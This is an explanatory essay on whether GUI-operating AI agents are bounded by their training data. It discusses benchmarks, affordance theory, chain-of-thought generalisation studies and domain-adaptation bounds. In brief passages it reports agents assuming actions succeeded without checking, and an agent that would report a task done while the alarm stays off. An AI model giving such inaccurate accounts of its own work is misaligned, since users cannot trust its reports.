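# Are AI agents that operate interfaces without understanding them bounded by their training data?

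## What is the difference between seeing an interface and understanding it?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by reading a screen and issuing actions such as clicks and keystrokes. It works through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons, menus and fields that people use to operate software, so it needs no special connection to the program. These agents book flights, answer emails and edit spreadsheets. On phones, they are often called mobile agents.

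*OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong et al., 2025), a survey of the field, traces early attempts to train such agents on web tasks back to 2017. General-purpose models took longer to become capable of these tasks, partly because they could describe a screenshot but could not give the position of anything in it. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that could return the coordinates of a point in a screenshot. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this, the software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time, so they could not reliably direct a mouse click.

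An agent can press the right button without understanding what it does. For example, it may have learned only that clicking a blue rectangle in the lower right corner usually finishes a form. On familiar forms, nobody would notice the difference between this agent and one that understands the button.

### One cycle of an agent

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who connect Claude to a desktop, describes a repeating cycle of screenshots and actions. The developer's program sends the model an instruction and a list of permitted actions. The current version has 17, including taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and waiting. The model usually requests a screenshot first, then replies with an action, such as a left click at (512, 742), measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The program performs the click and returns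 a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next action. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting an action or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The model doesn't operate the computer directly. The software around it, called the harness, controls what the model sees, remembers and may do. The harness can also run several actions in a row, such as a click followed by typing, before it sends the model a new screenshot. If one action fails, the harness should skip the rest, because text typed after a missed click would go in the wrong place.

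We can't tell from the coordinates (512, 742) alone why the model chose them. It may understand the program in detail, or the screen may resemble many earlier ones.

Agents commonly take one of two inputs. *GUI-Eyes* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes vision-driven agents, which work from screenshots, from structure-driven agents, which read the code or markup behind the interface. Some agents receive both. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent in its Android experiments a screenshot and a filtered accessibility tree from the same moment, and allowed six actions: tap, long press, swipe, type, press a key, and wait.

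An accessibility tree is a machine-readable list of the elements on a screen, originally made for screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind users. A typical entry gives an element's role (button), its name ("Add alarm") and its position. The list saves the agent from having to recognise a button from its pixels, but it leaves out a lot. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking page behind a privacy dialog that had to be dealt with first. The tree listed the elements of the dialog and the page together, and the agent kept trying to press things behind the dialog. When the agent worked from a screenshot instead, it recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong spot. The tree also gives little information about what each element does, and Takeshita and colleagues point out that the agent has to infer which button performs which operation.

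### How agents are trained

Most developers start with a model pretrained on very large collections of general text and images, and many then train it further on material about interfaces. The survey by Hu and colleagues lists such material as web pages from public crawls, screenshots of whole websites with the positions of their elements, and more than 3 million phone interactions. One team gathered those interactions with a program that worked through every element on every page it reached.

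Fine-tuning on recorded sessions comes next. A session is a sequence of screens and actions that completes a task, and the model learns to produce the recorded action when it receives the recorded screen. People perform some of these sessions, and some researchers have created others by having a language model translate each written step of an online tutorial into an action.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a score, and shifts toward behaviour that scores well. What it can learn depends on what the score measures. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the reward depended on how closely the purchased product matched the user's request, so the agent had to complete the whole purchase. Chen and colleagues trained their model mainly to find things on the screen. Their accuracy reward is 1 if the predicted point falls inside the target's box and 0 otherwise. A model could earn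 that reward every time without knowing what happens after the click.

General pretraining matters a great deal for any argument about training data because the public web contains software manuals, help forums, the source code of interfaces and a vast number of screenshots. A model may therefore have been trained on a written explanation of how a clock app works long before it is trained on a recorded session in one, and it may have learned a good deal about an app that appears in no recorded session.

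### Four abilities, one alarm

Tran and colleagues use the instruction "set an alarm for 6:00 PM" to explain when two tasks on different apps count as the same task. The agent succeeds if the phone ends up with an enabled alarm for 6:00 PM, whatever screens the agent went through to set it. Their test suite includes six Android clock apps, but two imaginary ones are enough here.

In the dial app, a round plus button at the bottom opens a clock face with AM and PM options. Pressing OK saves the alarm and switches it on. In the keypad app, the command for a new alarm is in a menu at the top, the user types the time in 24-hour form, and a tick icon saves it. The new alarm stays off until the user flips a switch beside it.

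To use either app, an agent must first be able to locate a control. Grounding usually means finding the place on the screen that an instruction such as "press the plus button" refers to, though some authors, including Hu and colleagues, use the word more broadly for turning any plan into an executable action. Grounding tests normally count an answer as correct if the point the agent picks is inside the target's box. *OmegaUse* (2026), in a review of earlier work, describes grounding as highly sensitive to screen resolution, the variety of layouts and shifts away from the training data. Written labels make targets much easier to find. On a test of professional software, the small model that Chen and colleagues trained found 62.8% of text targets and 15.7% of icons.

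Naming is the ability to recognise what kind of thing a control is, such as a switch, a tick icon or digits that show a time. An agent that can name everything on both screens could describe them accurately but might still not know that OK in the dial app activates the alarm, while the tick in the keypad app only stores it.

*AutoGUI* (2025) offers a practical way to define what it means to know a control's function. Hongxin Li and colleagues had a program operate a control and compare the accessibility trees from before and after, line by line. A language model then received the list of added, deleted and renamed elements and described what the control was for. This approach treats a control's function as the changes it causes, regardless of its colour or shape.

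The fourth ability is knowing how states and actions are related. In the keypad app, 6:00 PM is 18:00. The switch does not exist until the alarm has been saved, and an alarm can be in the list but still be off. An agent that stops at the tick will report success and leave the user with an alarm that never rings. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes makes a related mistake, proceeding as if an action had worked without checking the result. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025), a set of questions covering 292 applications, found that the models it tested generally knew what individual controls were for but lacked the knowledge to track a system's state or judge how far a task had progressed.

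An interface's semantic structure can be defined as what each control does, which state it leads to, and what stays the same when its appearance changes. Understanding here means knowing that structure, which can be tested, and the term implies nothing about inner experience.

Whether the four abilities are separate is partly an empirical question. Developers do train them separately. For *UIPro* (2025), Li's group generated different exercises for finding a control from its appearance, displayed text, icon type or function, or from the user's intention. The clearest evidence that a model can have one ability without another is in *AutoGUI-v2* (2026), a benchmark of 2,753 questions about screenshots from six operating systems. Some questions describe what a control does and ask the model to find it. Others highlight a control and ask, in multiple-choice form, what using it would do.

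In tests on single controls, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right place from a description of function only 3.8% of the time, but it picked the right outcome in 66.5% of the multiple-choice questions. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B, whose makers had trained it on interface tasks, scored 71.1% and 61.3%. Guessing can raise a multiple-choice score, so a model's two scores can't be compared directly, but the two models rank in opposite order on the two tests. GPT-5 seems to have had trouble producing coordinates, a skill that general models lacked before 2024. Misunderstanding the controls doesn't explain its low score, because it did about as badly, at 4.8%, when the description gave only the control's appearance.

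Most of the models that could place a click reliably located controls less often from their function than from their appearance. Qwen3-VL-32B located 80.7% of controls from their appearance, about ten percentage points more than from their function. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with 55.5% from appearance and 67.7% from function. Some of the wrong answers described what a similar-looking control on the same screen would do, and others described something unrelated. A smaller Qwen model chose the similar-looking control's outcome in 27.2% of questions and an unrelated one in 15.7%, whereas GPT-5 chose the two kinds about equally often. These models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are better evidence that seeing an interface and understanding it are distinct abilities than of how well current agents perform.

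In the same study, Gemini handled search bars and close buttons well but could not predict the effect of the small arrow beside a collapsible folder. A search bar looks and works much the same everywhere, but the arrow opens a closed folder and closes an open one, so its effect depends on the current state.

### Why looks are often enough

Appearance is a good guide to function because designers have worked to make it one. The standard terms come from the psychologist and designer Donald Norman. In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, Norman (2013) defines an affordance as a relationship between an object and whoever uses it that determines how the object could be used. A chair affords sitting, but it affords lifting only to someone strong enough. A signifier is a perceivable cue that shows what to do and where. An arrow drawn at the edge of a touch screen is a signifier because it shows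 the user that a swipe in that direction will do something. It adds no new affordance, since the screen already affords touching over its whole surface.

Most on-screen signifiers work by convention. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions, and Design*, gives the example of the scroll bar. Dragging the bar down moves the page up, but other arrangements would work equally well. Touch screens adopted the opposite one, in which the page follows the finger. Users of either have learned the rule. Norman writes that conventions are slow to spread and slow to disappear, and that designers violate them only at great risk.

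This stability makes it possible to operate software by sight. If nearly every magnifying glass starts a search and nearly every cross closes a window, a system that has learned which shapes go with which actions has learned a real regularity, and it will do well wherever designers follow the convention. People also rely on learned associations like these. Norman describes a couple who owned a washer-dryer with bewildering controls. The wife, a physician, had memorised one setting and tried to ignore the rest. Her laundry presumably came out clean, but she could not have said much about the machine, and she would have needed the manual to use a different model.

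Problems arise when a control's appearance doesn't match its function. The toilet door on some American trains has a handle that looks as if it should be pulled, but the passenger has to turn the handle and slide the door. *InfraMind* (2025) deals with software for managing industrial facilities, which has many custom-made controls that general-purpose agents do not easily understand. There may be no convention for these controls to break, because few people outside the industry have ever seen them. The tick in the keypad app is a milder but perhaps more misleading case, because it looks like the end of the task but isn't.

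According to Norman, people get through such cases by using a conceptual model, an idea of how the thing works that need not be accurate. His essay *Signifiers, not affordances* (2008) compares people to detectives, who gather cues to build internal models of what things mean and how they operate. Someone who knows that an alarm can exist without being switched on will look for the switch, even in an app that hides it.

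### What counts as unfamiliar

The training distribution is the range of examples, with their relative frequencies, from which a model's training data were drawn. A screen can be new and still fall within this distribution. If the recorded sessions include the dial app, a screenshot of that app with tomorrow's date and a different wallpaper is new, but recording more sessions of the same kind would soon have produced something like it. A situation is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in a way that sampling more of the same data would not have covered.

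It is hard to tell which apps are new to a computer-use agent. The keypad app could be missing from every recorded session and still have a help page in the model's pretraining data. Tran and colleagues note that outsiders generally don't know which apps proprietary and GUI-trained models have already encountered, and therefore do not present their experiment as a strict test on unseen apps. Any claim that such agents are "bounded" by their data is subject to the same uncertainty, and "bounded" could also mean several things.

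Experimenters can still change one thing about a task that an agent performs well and measure what happens. The changes fall into four kinds.

| Change | In the clock example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New appearance | The dial app's plus button becomes a grey square and moves to the top | Wording, functions, order of steps |
| New wording | "OK" becomes "Done" and "Alarm" becomes "Wake-up" | Layout, functions, order of steps |
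| New application | The keypad app replaces the dial app | The goal, and what an alarm is |
| New rules | In the dial app, Cancel now saves the alarm and OK discards it | The goal, the wording and the look of every screen |

Changing an interface's appearance mainly tests whether an agent can locate the controls, and changing its wording mainly tests whether the agent can name them. An agent that copes with both changes may have only good image recognition and a good vocabulary. A new application changes many things at once. When Tran and colleagues selected apps for their experiment, they compared the apps' menu depth, how standard their controls were, how crowded their home screens were, how they named things, which gestures they used and how many main screens they had. If an agent succeeds less often in one app than in another, the cause could be any of these differences or a difference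 in rules that nobody had listed.

New rules are the most direct test of semantic structure, because knowing the usual rules misleads the agent. Every cue in the altered dial app points to OK, and the better an agent has learned the usual convention, the more confidently it will press the wrong button. The time-setting screen doesn't show the swap, so the agent can only discover it by pressing a button and then checking the list of alarms.

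## Why might a lack of understanding confine an agent to its training data?

An agent that presses OK in the altered dial app discards the alarm. According to the argument for a general limit, this mistake is typical of agents that know only how controls look. The argument starts from the fact that more than one rule will fit any set of recorded sessions.

Suppose that in every recorded session the button that saves the alarm is labelled OK and sits in the lower right corner. A policy is a rule for choosing an action on each screen. From these sessions, a model could learn to press whatever looks like that button, or it could learn to press whatever saves the alarm. The argument then has six steps:

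1. Many policies fit the same recorded sessions.
2. Some of them follow a control's appearance, and others follow its function.
3. Training rewards both kinds equally.
4. The model learns a policy that follows appearance.
5. Where appearance and function come apart, that policy chooses the wrong action.
6. The agent therefore works only where new screens resemble its training data.

When a model learns by imitation, the third step follows from how the model is scored. The score is an average, over the recorded screens, of how well the model's actions match the recorded ones. Two policies that choose the same action on every recorded screen therefore get the same score, however much they differ on other screens.

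The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Equal scores mean only that the model could learn to follow appearance. Whether it does depends on which rule the network learns more easily, which we can find out only by experiment.

The last step also goes a little too far. The argument gives reason to expect failure where familiar cues stop being reliable, not in every new app. An agent that looks for OK buttons will manage well in a clock app that isn't in its training data, as long as the designer followed the convention. It will fail in an app that looks exactly like those in its training data but has one rule changed.

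### Ways to break the argument

More varied training data would weaken the first step. If the recorded sessions include the keypad app, a policy of stopping at anything that looks like a final confirmation gets some of them wrong, so training pushes the model away from it. A more complicated surface policy might still fit the data, such as flipping a switch after the tick in any app that looks like the keypad app. But each added app makes such a policy longer, and a rule about function may become easier to learn.

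Rewards for outcomes target the third step. If an agent earns a reward only when the phone ends up with an enabled alarm, it gets nothing for pressing a convincing button that discards the alarm. In ordinary clock apps, however, both policies set the alarm and earn the reward, so the reward separates them only if training includes apps whose appearance is misleading. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) states a similar condition in its title. In one of its experiments, a transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained on problems that took at most four steps and also learned to solve problems that took more.

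Pretraining matters to the fourth step because a model trained on text about alarms may learn "save the alarm" more easily than a catalogue of button shapes. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research company Answer.AI, built an early pretrained language model on a similar premise. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* (2026), an interview with Tim Scarfe, he describes his hypothesis that a network could predict text well only by forming abstractions. His example is a sentence about a veto by the US president of 1956. Predicting the next word requires knowing who the president was, and also that there are such things as presidents, leaders and groups with hierarchies.

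The final step assumes that an agent learns nothing after its training ends. An agent that presses OK, checks the list, finds no alarm and then tries Cancel has made the predicted mistake and still completed the task. To recover this way, it has to check the result and remember what it found.

### What "bounded" might mean

People who call a system "bounded by its training distribution" may mean any of three things. Each claim also changes depending on whether it is about only the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or the whole system, including the model's context, tools and harness.

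| Claim | About the weights alone | About the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Modest: there is no guarantee outside the training distribution | What the model learned from the dial app may not suit the keypad app | The agent may not find the right help page, or may misread it |
| Graded: performance falls with distance from the training distribution | Without outside help, the model succeeds less often as apps become less familiar | It succeeds less often even when it can read, search and try again |
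| Strong: success outside the training distribution is impossible | The model cannot choose the right actions in a sufficiently unfamiliar app | No amount of reading, experimenting or tool use can complete the task |

The first three steps of the argument are enough for the modest claim about the weights. The graded claim also needs evidence that models tend to follow appearance. The strong claim about a whole system further requires showing that nothing the agent reads or tries can correct it.

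People often move between these claims without noticing. In the same interview, released in March 2026, Howard said that language models can't extrapolate outside their training distribution, which is the strong claim. A couple of minutes later, he said that this type of mathematical model "can do it, but it won't do it well", which is close to the graded claim. He compared the problem to fitting a curve through points on a graph, where the curve can shoot off in any direction beyond the points. Whether that comparison suits a network with thousands of inputs is a mathematical question. It illustrates a lack of control outside the data, but it doesn't show that every answer there must be wrong.

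In his daily use of models for research on things nobody has built before, Howard sees them go from extremely clever to missing basic facts about how the world works. He also described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, that Anthropic had its model Claude write in the programming language Rust. Claude had no access to the source code of existing compilers while it worked. But Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, recognised in Claude's compiler a design choice of his own that he now considers a mistake and that, according to Howard, nobody else makes. Good design choices can be reached independently, so a copied mistake is better evidence that the model was drawing on its training data. However, this is evidence about the origin of one part of the program, and much weaker evidence about what the model could do without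 such a precedent.

In *LLMs, Interpolation, and the Ossification of CLIs*, E. Ordano quotes Howard and partly disagrees, arguing that models can also extrapolate from what they read while working. Ordano's example is Headscale, a program for managing private networks through typed commands. In May 2025, its developers replaced the command "routes enable" with "nodes approve-routes". The coding agent Claude Code typed the old command whenever Ordano asked it to use Headscale, received an error and tried variations. Eventually it found a discussion of the change online and worked out the problem.

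The weights strongly favoured the "routes" command, which the software no longer recognised, but the system as a whole worked around the problem. The error message was little help because it only identified the command as unknown. Ordano suggests that it should name the replacement. The new command also behaves differently. It replaces the entire list of approved routes, so an agent that learned only the new name could approve one route and unintentionally remove all the others.

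This distinction also came up in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter argued that people should assess the complete agent instead of the language model inside it. Another thought that many apparent failures outside the training distribution happen because the model hasn't been told enough about the problem or what the user wants. This can be tested by giving the model a page of background information without changing its weights. If that fixes the failure, the weights did not make success impossible. However, the agent's job includes finding the right information, and the same commenter found models bad at this.

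### Arithmetic and a shuffled alphabet

The case for the strong claim is easiest to see in arithmetic. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a post on the blog of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the AI researcher Walid Saba imagines two agents asked to evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). One contains procedures for addition and multiplication. The other has learned from many examples and answers by finding the most similar one, like a lookup table that tolerates inexact matches. Both can answer 21, but only the first is prepared for any other numbers, because its procedures work for every pair. It can also explain how it got the answer.

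Saba concludes that the second agent "will always fail" on data outside its training distribution, and that larger networks or more data would not help. The example does show why a general rule is valuable, just as knowing that an alarm must be enabled helps in any clock app.

The conclusion depends on describing the second agent as a lookup table. A network trained on many sums might learn to look up similar sums or to follow a procedure for adding. Learning from examples doesn't determine which it learns, just as the recorded sessions don't determine which policy an agent learns. Saba also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 could not solve a simple sliding-tile puzzle, but the failures of two models, both now old, cannot show that every network will always fail. If the second agent can use a calculator, it can evaluate expressions that its weights could not handle, so the strong claim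 would not hold for the whole system.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a more cautious case in Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*. She describes the core of understanding as "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". She and Martha Lewis tested language models for this with letter puzzles, such as what ijkl should become if abcd becomes abce. People usually answer ijkm, and so did the models.

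Mitchell and Lewis then changed the order of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. The puzzle still asked for the next item in a sequence, but knowledge of the usual order was now misleading, as it would be if the rules changed in the dial app. People still did well, but all the GPT models tested did worse. The results support the graded claim for the models of the time. Mitchell does not rule out that AI could one day understand in this sense, but she doubts that large language models are the way to achieve it.

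### When the argument becomes circular

The argument about agents would be true automatically if Mitchell's description of understanding were taken as a definition. If understanding means doing the right thing in new situations, an agent without it fails in new situations by definition. No experiment could show otherwise, and the failure would not need to be explained in terms of appearance and function.

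The other half of the argument can also become circular. Someone might conclude that a task was outside a model's training distribution because the model failed at it, or inside because the model succeeded. A commenter in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* objected that this reasoning explains nothing unless the failures can be predicted. Predicting them is especially difficult if "inside" includes every possible recombination of everything anyone has written.

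To avoid the first circle, we need to measure understanding separately from success in new applications. Mitchell describes human concepts as mental models that let people predict the results of their actions. An experimenter could test for this by asking an agent what will change when it presses a control in a familiar app, then pressing the control and comparing the prediction with the result. The multiple-choice questions in *AutoGUI-v2* already test something similar.

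If this argument is right, then among agents that do equally well in familiar apps, those that are worse at predicting the effects of their actions should see their success rates fall more when the app changes. If the success rates of good and poor predictors fall equally, this kind of understanding doesn't explain the limit.

Another criterion is whether an agent still works after an experimenter renames the controls without changing what they do. Renaming is a small departure from the training data, so this measure is less independent than prediction. An agent could also pass by knowing many synonyms. But a failure after renaming shows that the agent relied on the old name.

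The second circle is harder to avoid because outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on. Researchers can be sure what is missing from the data only if they control all of it.

### Models with known training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) generated their own training data and trained models from scratch to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The experiment involved no interfaces, but it tests the same argument under much more controlled conditions.

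Each problem consisted of a four-letter string and two operations. There are 456,976 possible strings. F1 moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so A becomes N. F2 shifts the letters one position along, with the letter at the end wrapping around. The model had to write the result of the first operation and then the final answer. The standard model was a tiny four-layer transformer.

When the test problems used the same combination of operations as the training data, the model got 100% right. When the combination was new, its accuracy fell to 1% or less, even if the training data had covered both operations.

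In one of the errors, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was told to apply F1 twice to the letters HUSP. It correctly changed HUSP to UHFC. For the second operation, it wrote F2 instead of F1 and moved the first letter to the end, giving HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because applying F1 twice moves each letter 26 places through the alphabet, back to where it started.

Two policies fit this model's training data: "do what the labels say" and "always apply F1 and then F2". Either would have earned a perfect score in training, and the model learned the second. The failure therefore illustrates the argument's first five steps, each of which we can check here.

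The models also failed when the length of the problem changed. Models trained on four-letter strings got none of the three-letter or five-letter strings right, and one model returned four letters when given five. Models trained on two operations failed when they had to perform one or three.

A little extra training on the new cases quickly restored performance. Zhao and colleagues see this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems without giving the model a general ability. But for agents that can keep learning, a limit that a few examples can remove is much less serious in practice than one that requires a new model.

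The paper describes chain-of-thought reasoning as "fundamentally bounded" by the difference between the training data and the test questions, but its theorem only sets an upper limit on a model's expected error. That limit rises as the difference grows. A higher limit doesn't mean the model will make more errors, so the evidence that performance collapses comes from the paper's experiments.

### Does the result apply to larger models?

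In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke doubts this. Goedecke describes the model as having about 600,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and argues that it may be too small for the reasoning that larger models can do. Goedecke also objects that following a fixed series of letter operations is computation rather than reasoning. Reasoning involves choosing between approaches, noticing a mistake and trying something else, and the experiment did not allow the model to do these things. The paper also did not compare the model with people, who often reason badly outside their own fields.

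Zhao and colleagues partly address the objection about size in the current version of their paper. They found similar failures in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They also further trained two much larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter problems. Both scored 100% on familiar combinations, but on new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%.

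These larger models had each been trained on about 3 million examples of a very narrow task. The result shows that pretraining doesn't prevent a model from learning a rigid habit when its later training is narrow enough. This matters for computer-use agents because developers often fine-tune large models on recorded sessions. The result is weaker evidence of what the same models would do if someone simply explained the two operations to them and let them check their work.

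Goedecke's point about computation is therefore somewhat persuasive for interfaces. The letter models answered without any feedback, whereas an agent in the dial app can return to the list and see that the alarm is missing. The objection about people is weaker against Mitchell and Lewis, who did compare the models with people and found that people coped better.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) obtained a very different result with a pretrained model in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They gave Qwen3-4B five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. In one set of experiments, they trained the model on a chosen operation only on its own, never in multi-step examples. They then tested the model on longer sequences that included it.

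On nine-step sequences, longer than any in training, the model got between 67% and 87% right, depending on which operation had been left out. When it had to answer without writing intermediate steps, its accuracy was below 10% in the results reported in full. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) also found that transformers could solve new compositional problems when their training data included intermediate steps.

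Two features of Liang and colleagues' training help explain the contrast. The model saw many combinations of operations, so no single fixed sequence could fit the data. It also wrote down the current string and the remaining operations after every step. Without that record, average accuracy on seven-step sequences fell from 85% to 68%. Variety still had limits, and so did training on single steps. A model trained only on one-step examples got 92% of three-step sequences right but only 22% of nine-step ones.

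The experiments count against a strong claim about new combinations but not against the graded claim, because accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer. Every step in Liang and colleagues' test was of a kind the model had practised. An agent in the keypad app may be able to combine familiar steps in the same way, but the test does not show that it could perform an operation it was not trained on.

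### A proof that was not in the data

Mathematics provides a more dramatic test of the strong claim. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n such pairs. If the grid is suitably rescaled, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make it grow much faster.

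He expected the maximum number of pairs to be n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n grows. For infinitely many values of n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, for some fixed positive δ. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI had not trained the general-purpose model specifically for mathematics or built a system around it to search for proof strategies.

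The model can't have copied its disproof of the unit distance conjecture from its training data, because nobody had found one. Much of what mathematicians had written would have suggested that the conjecture was true. Timothy Gowers writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) that he had never thought of trying to disprove it.

The proof uses existing mathematical tools. It replaces the number system behind Erdős's grid with more complicated ones from algebraic number theory, and specialists already knew the results needed to show that suitable systems exist. Thomas Bloom says that, in hindsight, the construction is a natural though highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's own. To find the construction, someone had to try seriously to disprove a widely believed conjecture, persist with an approach that looked unpromising,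 and know an unrelated area of mathematics well.

A defender of the strong claim could therefore call the proof a recombination of known ideas. Two months before this result, Howard had said that earlier AI solutions to Erdős's problems combined closely related things that people had already worked out. This proof, however, combined ideas from distant fields, and experts had missed the connection for almost 80 years. If the training distribution includes everything that can be made by combining known ideas in this way, the strong claim no longer rules out much that anyone could want an agent to do.

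The proof shows that a model can produce solutions that don't already exist in its training data. Gowers doubts that anyone could now identify a mathematical ability that people have and AI lacks in principle. He thinks any remaining difference is probably one of efficiency. The graded claim could still be true, because a model could solve some very unfamiliar problems but fail more often as problems become less familiar.

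Interfaces differ from this problem, where the model could work out everything it needed from rules of mathematics it had already learned. An agent can't deduce the swap in the altered dial app this way, so it has to act and observe what happens. It also can't always undo a wrong action, such as sending an email, the way it could discard a failed line of proof.

The two cases also require different levels of reliability. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and one correct proof was enough to settle this problem. Someone who relies on an agent to set an alarm needs it to work every morning.

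## What do theorems say about acting outside the training data?

Nobody can test an agent in every app it might use, so only mathematics could guarantee that it will work in unfamiliar apps or prove that it can't. Several theorems are relevant, but most concern classifiers, imitators or decision-makers in general, not agents that use software. How far they apply to such agents depends on their assumptions.

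### When is an input outside the data?

Howard's comparison with a curve that shoots off beyond its data points has a standard mathematical version. A model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolates when the input lies outside it. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For points on a line, it is the segment from the smallest to the largest. For points on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

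In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that new examples almost never lie between old ones when the inputs have more than about 100 dimensions. People who say that a network "only interpolates" usually imagine that they do. The paper starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of N earlier points (the smallest convex region containing them) if N is below 2<sup>d/2</sup>/d, and almost certainly inside if N is above it. That threshold is about 1,100 points for 30 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. A 1920 by 1080 colour screenshot has about 6.2 million dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

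Balestriero and colleagues also tested standard image collections, because real images are not spread evenly through a ball. In one test, they used a pretrained network that summarises each image in 512 numbers. When they looked at only 10 of those numbers, 90% of the ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. When they looked at 30, only 1% did. Image classifiers still do well on test images outside the hull, so under this definition they routinely extrapolate successfully.

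*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that images often lie on a shape with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible pixels. Balestriero and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They showed that even when all the data lie along a single curve, new points still fall outside the hull if the curve winds through enough dimensions. Their result about hulls is correct, but the hull may be the wrong thing to measure. They end their own paper by calling for definitions of interpolation and extrapolation that match performance better.

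Whether a screenshot lies inside the hull doesn't predict whether the agent will succeed in the clock apps. A screenshot of the dial app with a new wallpaper almost certainly lies outside the hull of the recorded screenshots, yet a new wallpaper should give an agent little trouble. If the functions of OK and Cancel are swapped, the time-setting screen can still match a recorded screenshot pixel for pixel. It then lies inside the hull, but the agent presses the wrong button. So the claim that a model "only interpolates" is false in the standard sense, and it has no other clear sense until someone defines one. This undermines one popular argument for the strong claim, but it doesn't show that models cope well with new apps.

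### A ceiling on the error

A better measure of distance would count only the differences that affect a model's decisions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use one. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether pressing a certain control will save the alarm. A domain is a distribution of inputs together with the right answers. A model learns a rule in an old domain, and someone then uses the rule in a new one, as when a spam filter trained on one group's email starts sorting another person's. The theorem gives a limit on the rule's error:

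error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½ × divergence + λ

To find the divergence, take any two rules that the model could have learned and ask how often they disagree in each domain. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two frequencies, over all pairs of rules. A change of wallpaper adds nothing to it if no available rule depends on the wallpaper. The last term, λ, belongs to the best shared rule, the single rule with the lowest total error over both domains, and it equals that total. (The full theorem has one more term, which allows for estimating the divergence from a limited sample.)

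Suppose a rule is wrong 5% of the time in the old domain, half the divergence is 0.30, and the best shared rule has a total error of 0.02. The limit is then 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.37.

The proof starts from the fact that, in the new domain, the learned rule can be wrong only where the best shared rule is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most 0.30 higher in the new domain than in the old one. In the old domain, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the learned rule's error of 0.05 plus the shared rule's error. The learned rule's error in the new domain is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.37, where 0.02 is the sum of the shared rule's errors in the two domains.

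This is an upper bound, and the real error may be far below it. The divergence depends on the pair of rules whose rate of disagreement changes most between the two domains, and the learned rule may behave nothing like either of them. Swapping the domains in the theorem also gives a lower bound of 0.05 − 0.30 − 0.02, which is below zero, so the theorem allows an error of 0% as well as one of 37%. As with the limit in Zhao and colleagues' paper, a higher upper bound doesn't have to mean more errors, so the theorem supports the modest claim but not the graded one.

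The altered dial app shows why the ceiling needs λ. Suppose that all the questions concern OK and Cancel on the time-setting screen. The screens look the same in both apps, so the divergence is zero, but every right answer has reversed. For any rule based on that screen alone, the error rates in the two apps add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the ceiling rules out no error rate. The actual error is also high, because a rule that was wrong 5% of the time in the original app is wrong 95% of the time in the altered one.

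Developers could estimate the divergence before release without knowing what any control does, for instance by training a classifier to tell screenshots of the old app from screenshots of the new one. But they can't estimate λ by comparing screenshots, because it depends on the right answers in the new app. λ also depends on what the rule may take as input. If the agent presses a button and then looks at the list of alarms, one rule can be right in both apps, and λ can fall back toward zero.

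### How mistakes multiply

Ben-David and colleagues assume that the inputs come from a fixed distribution. This assumption fails for an agent because each action helps determine the next screen. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies how this affects a learner that copies an expert.

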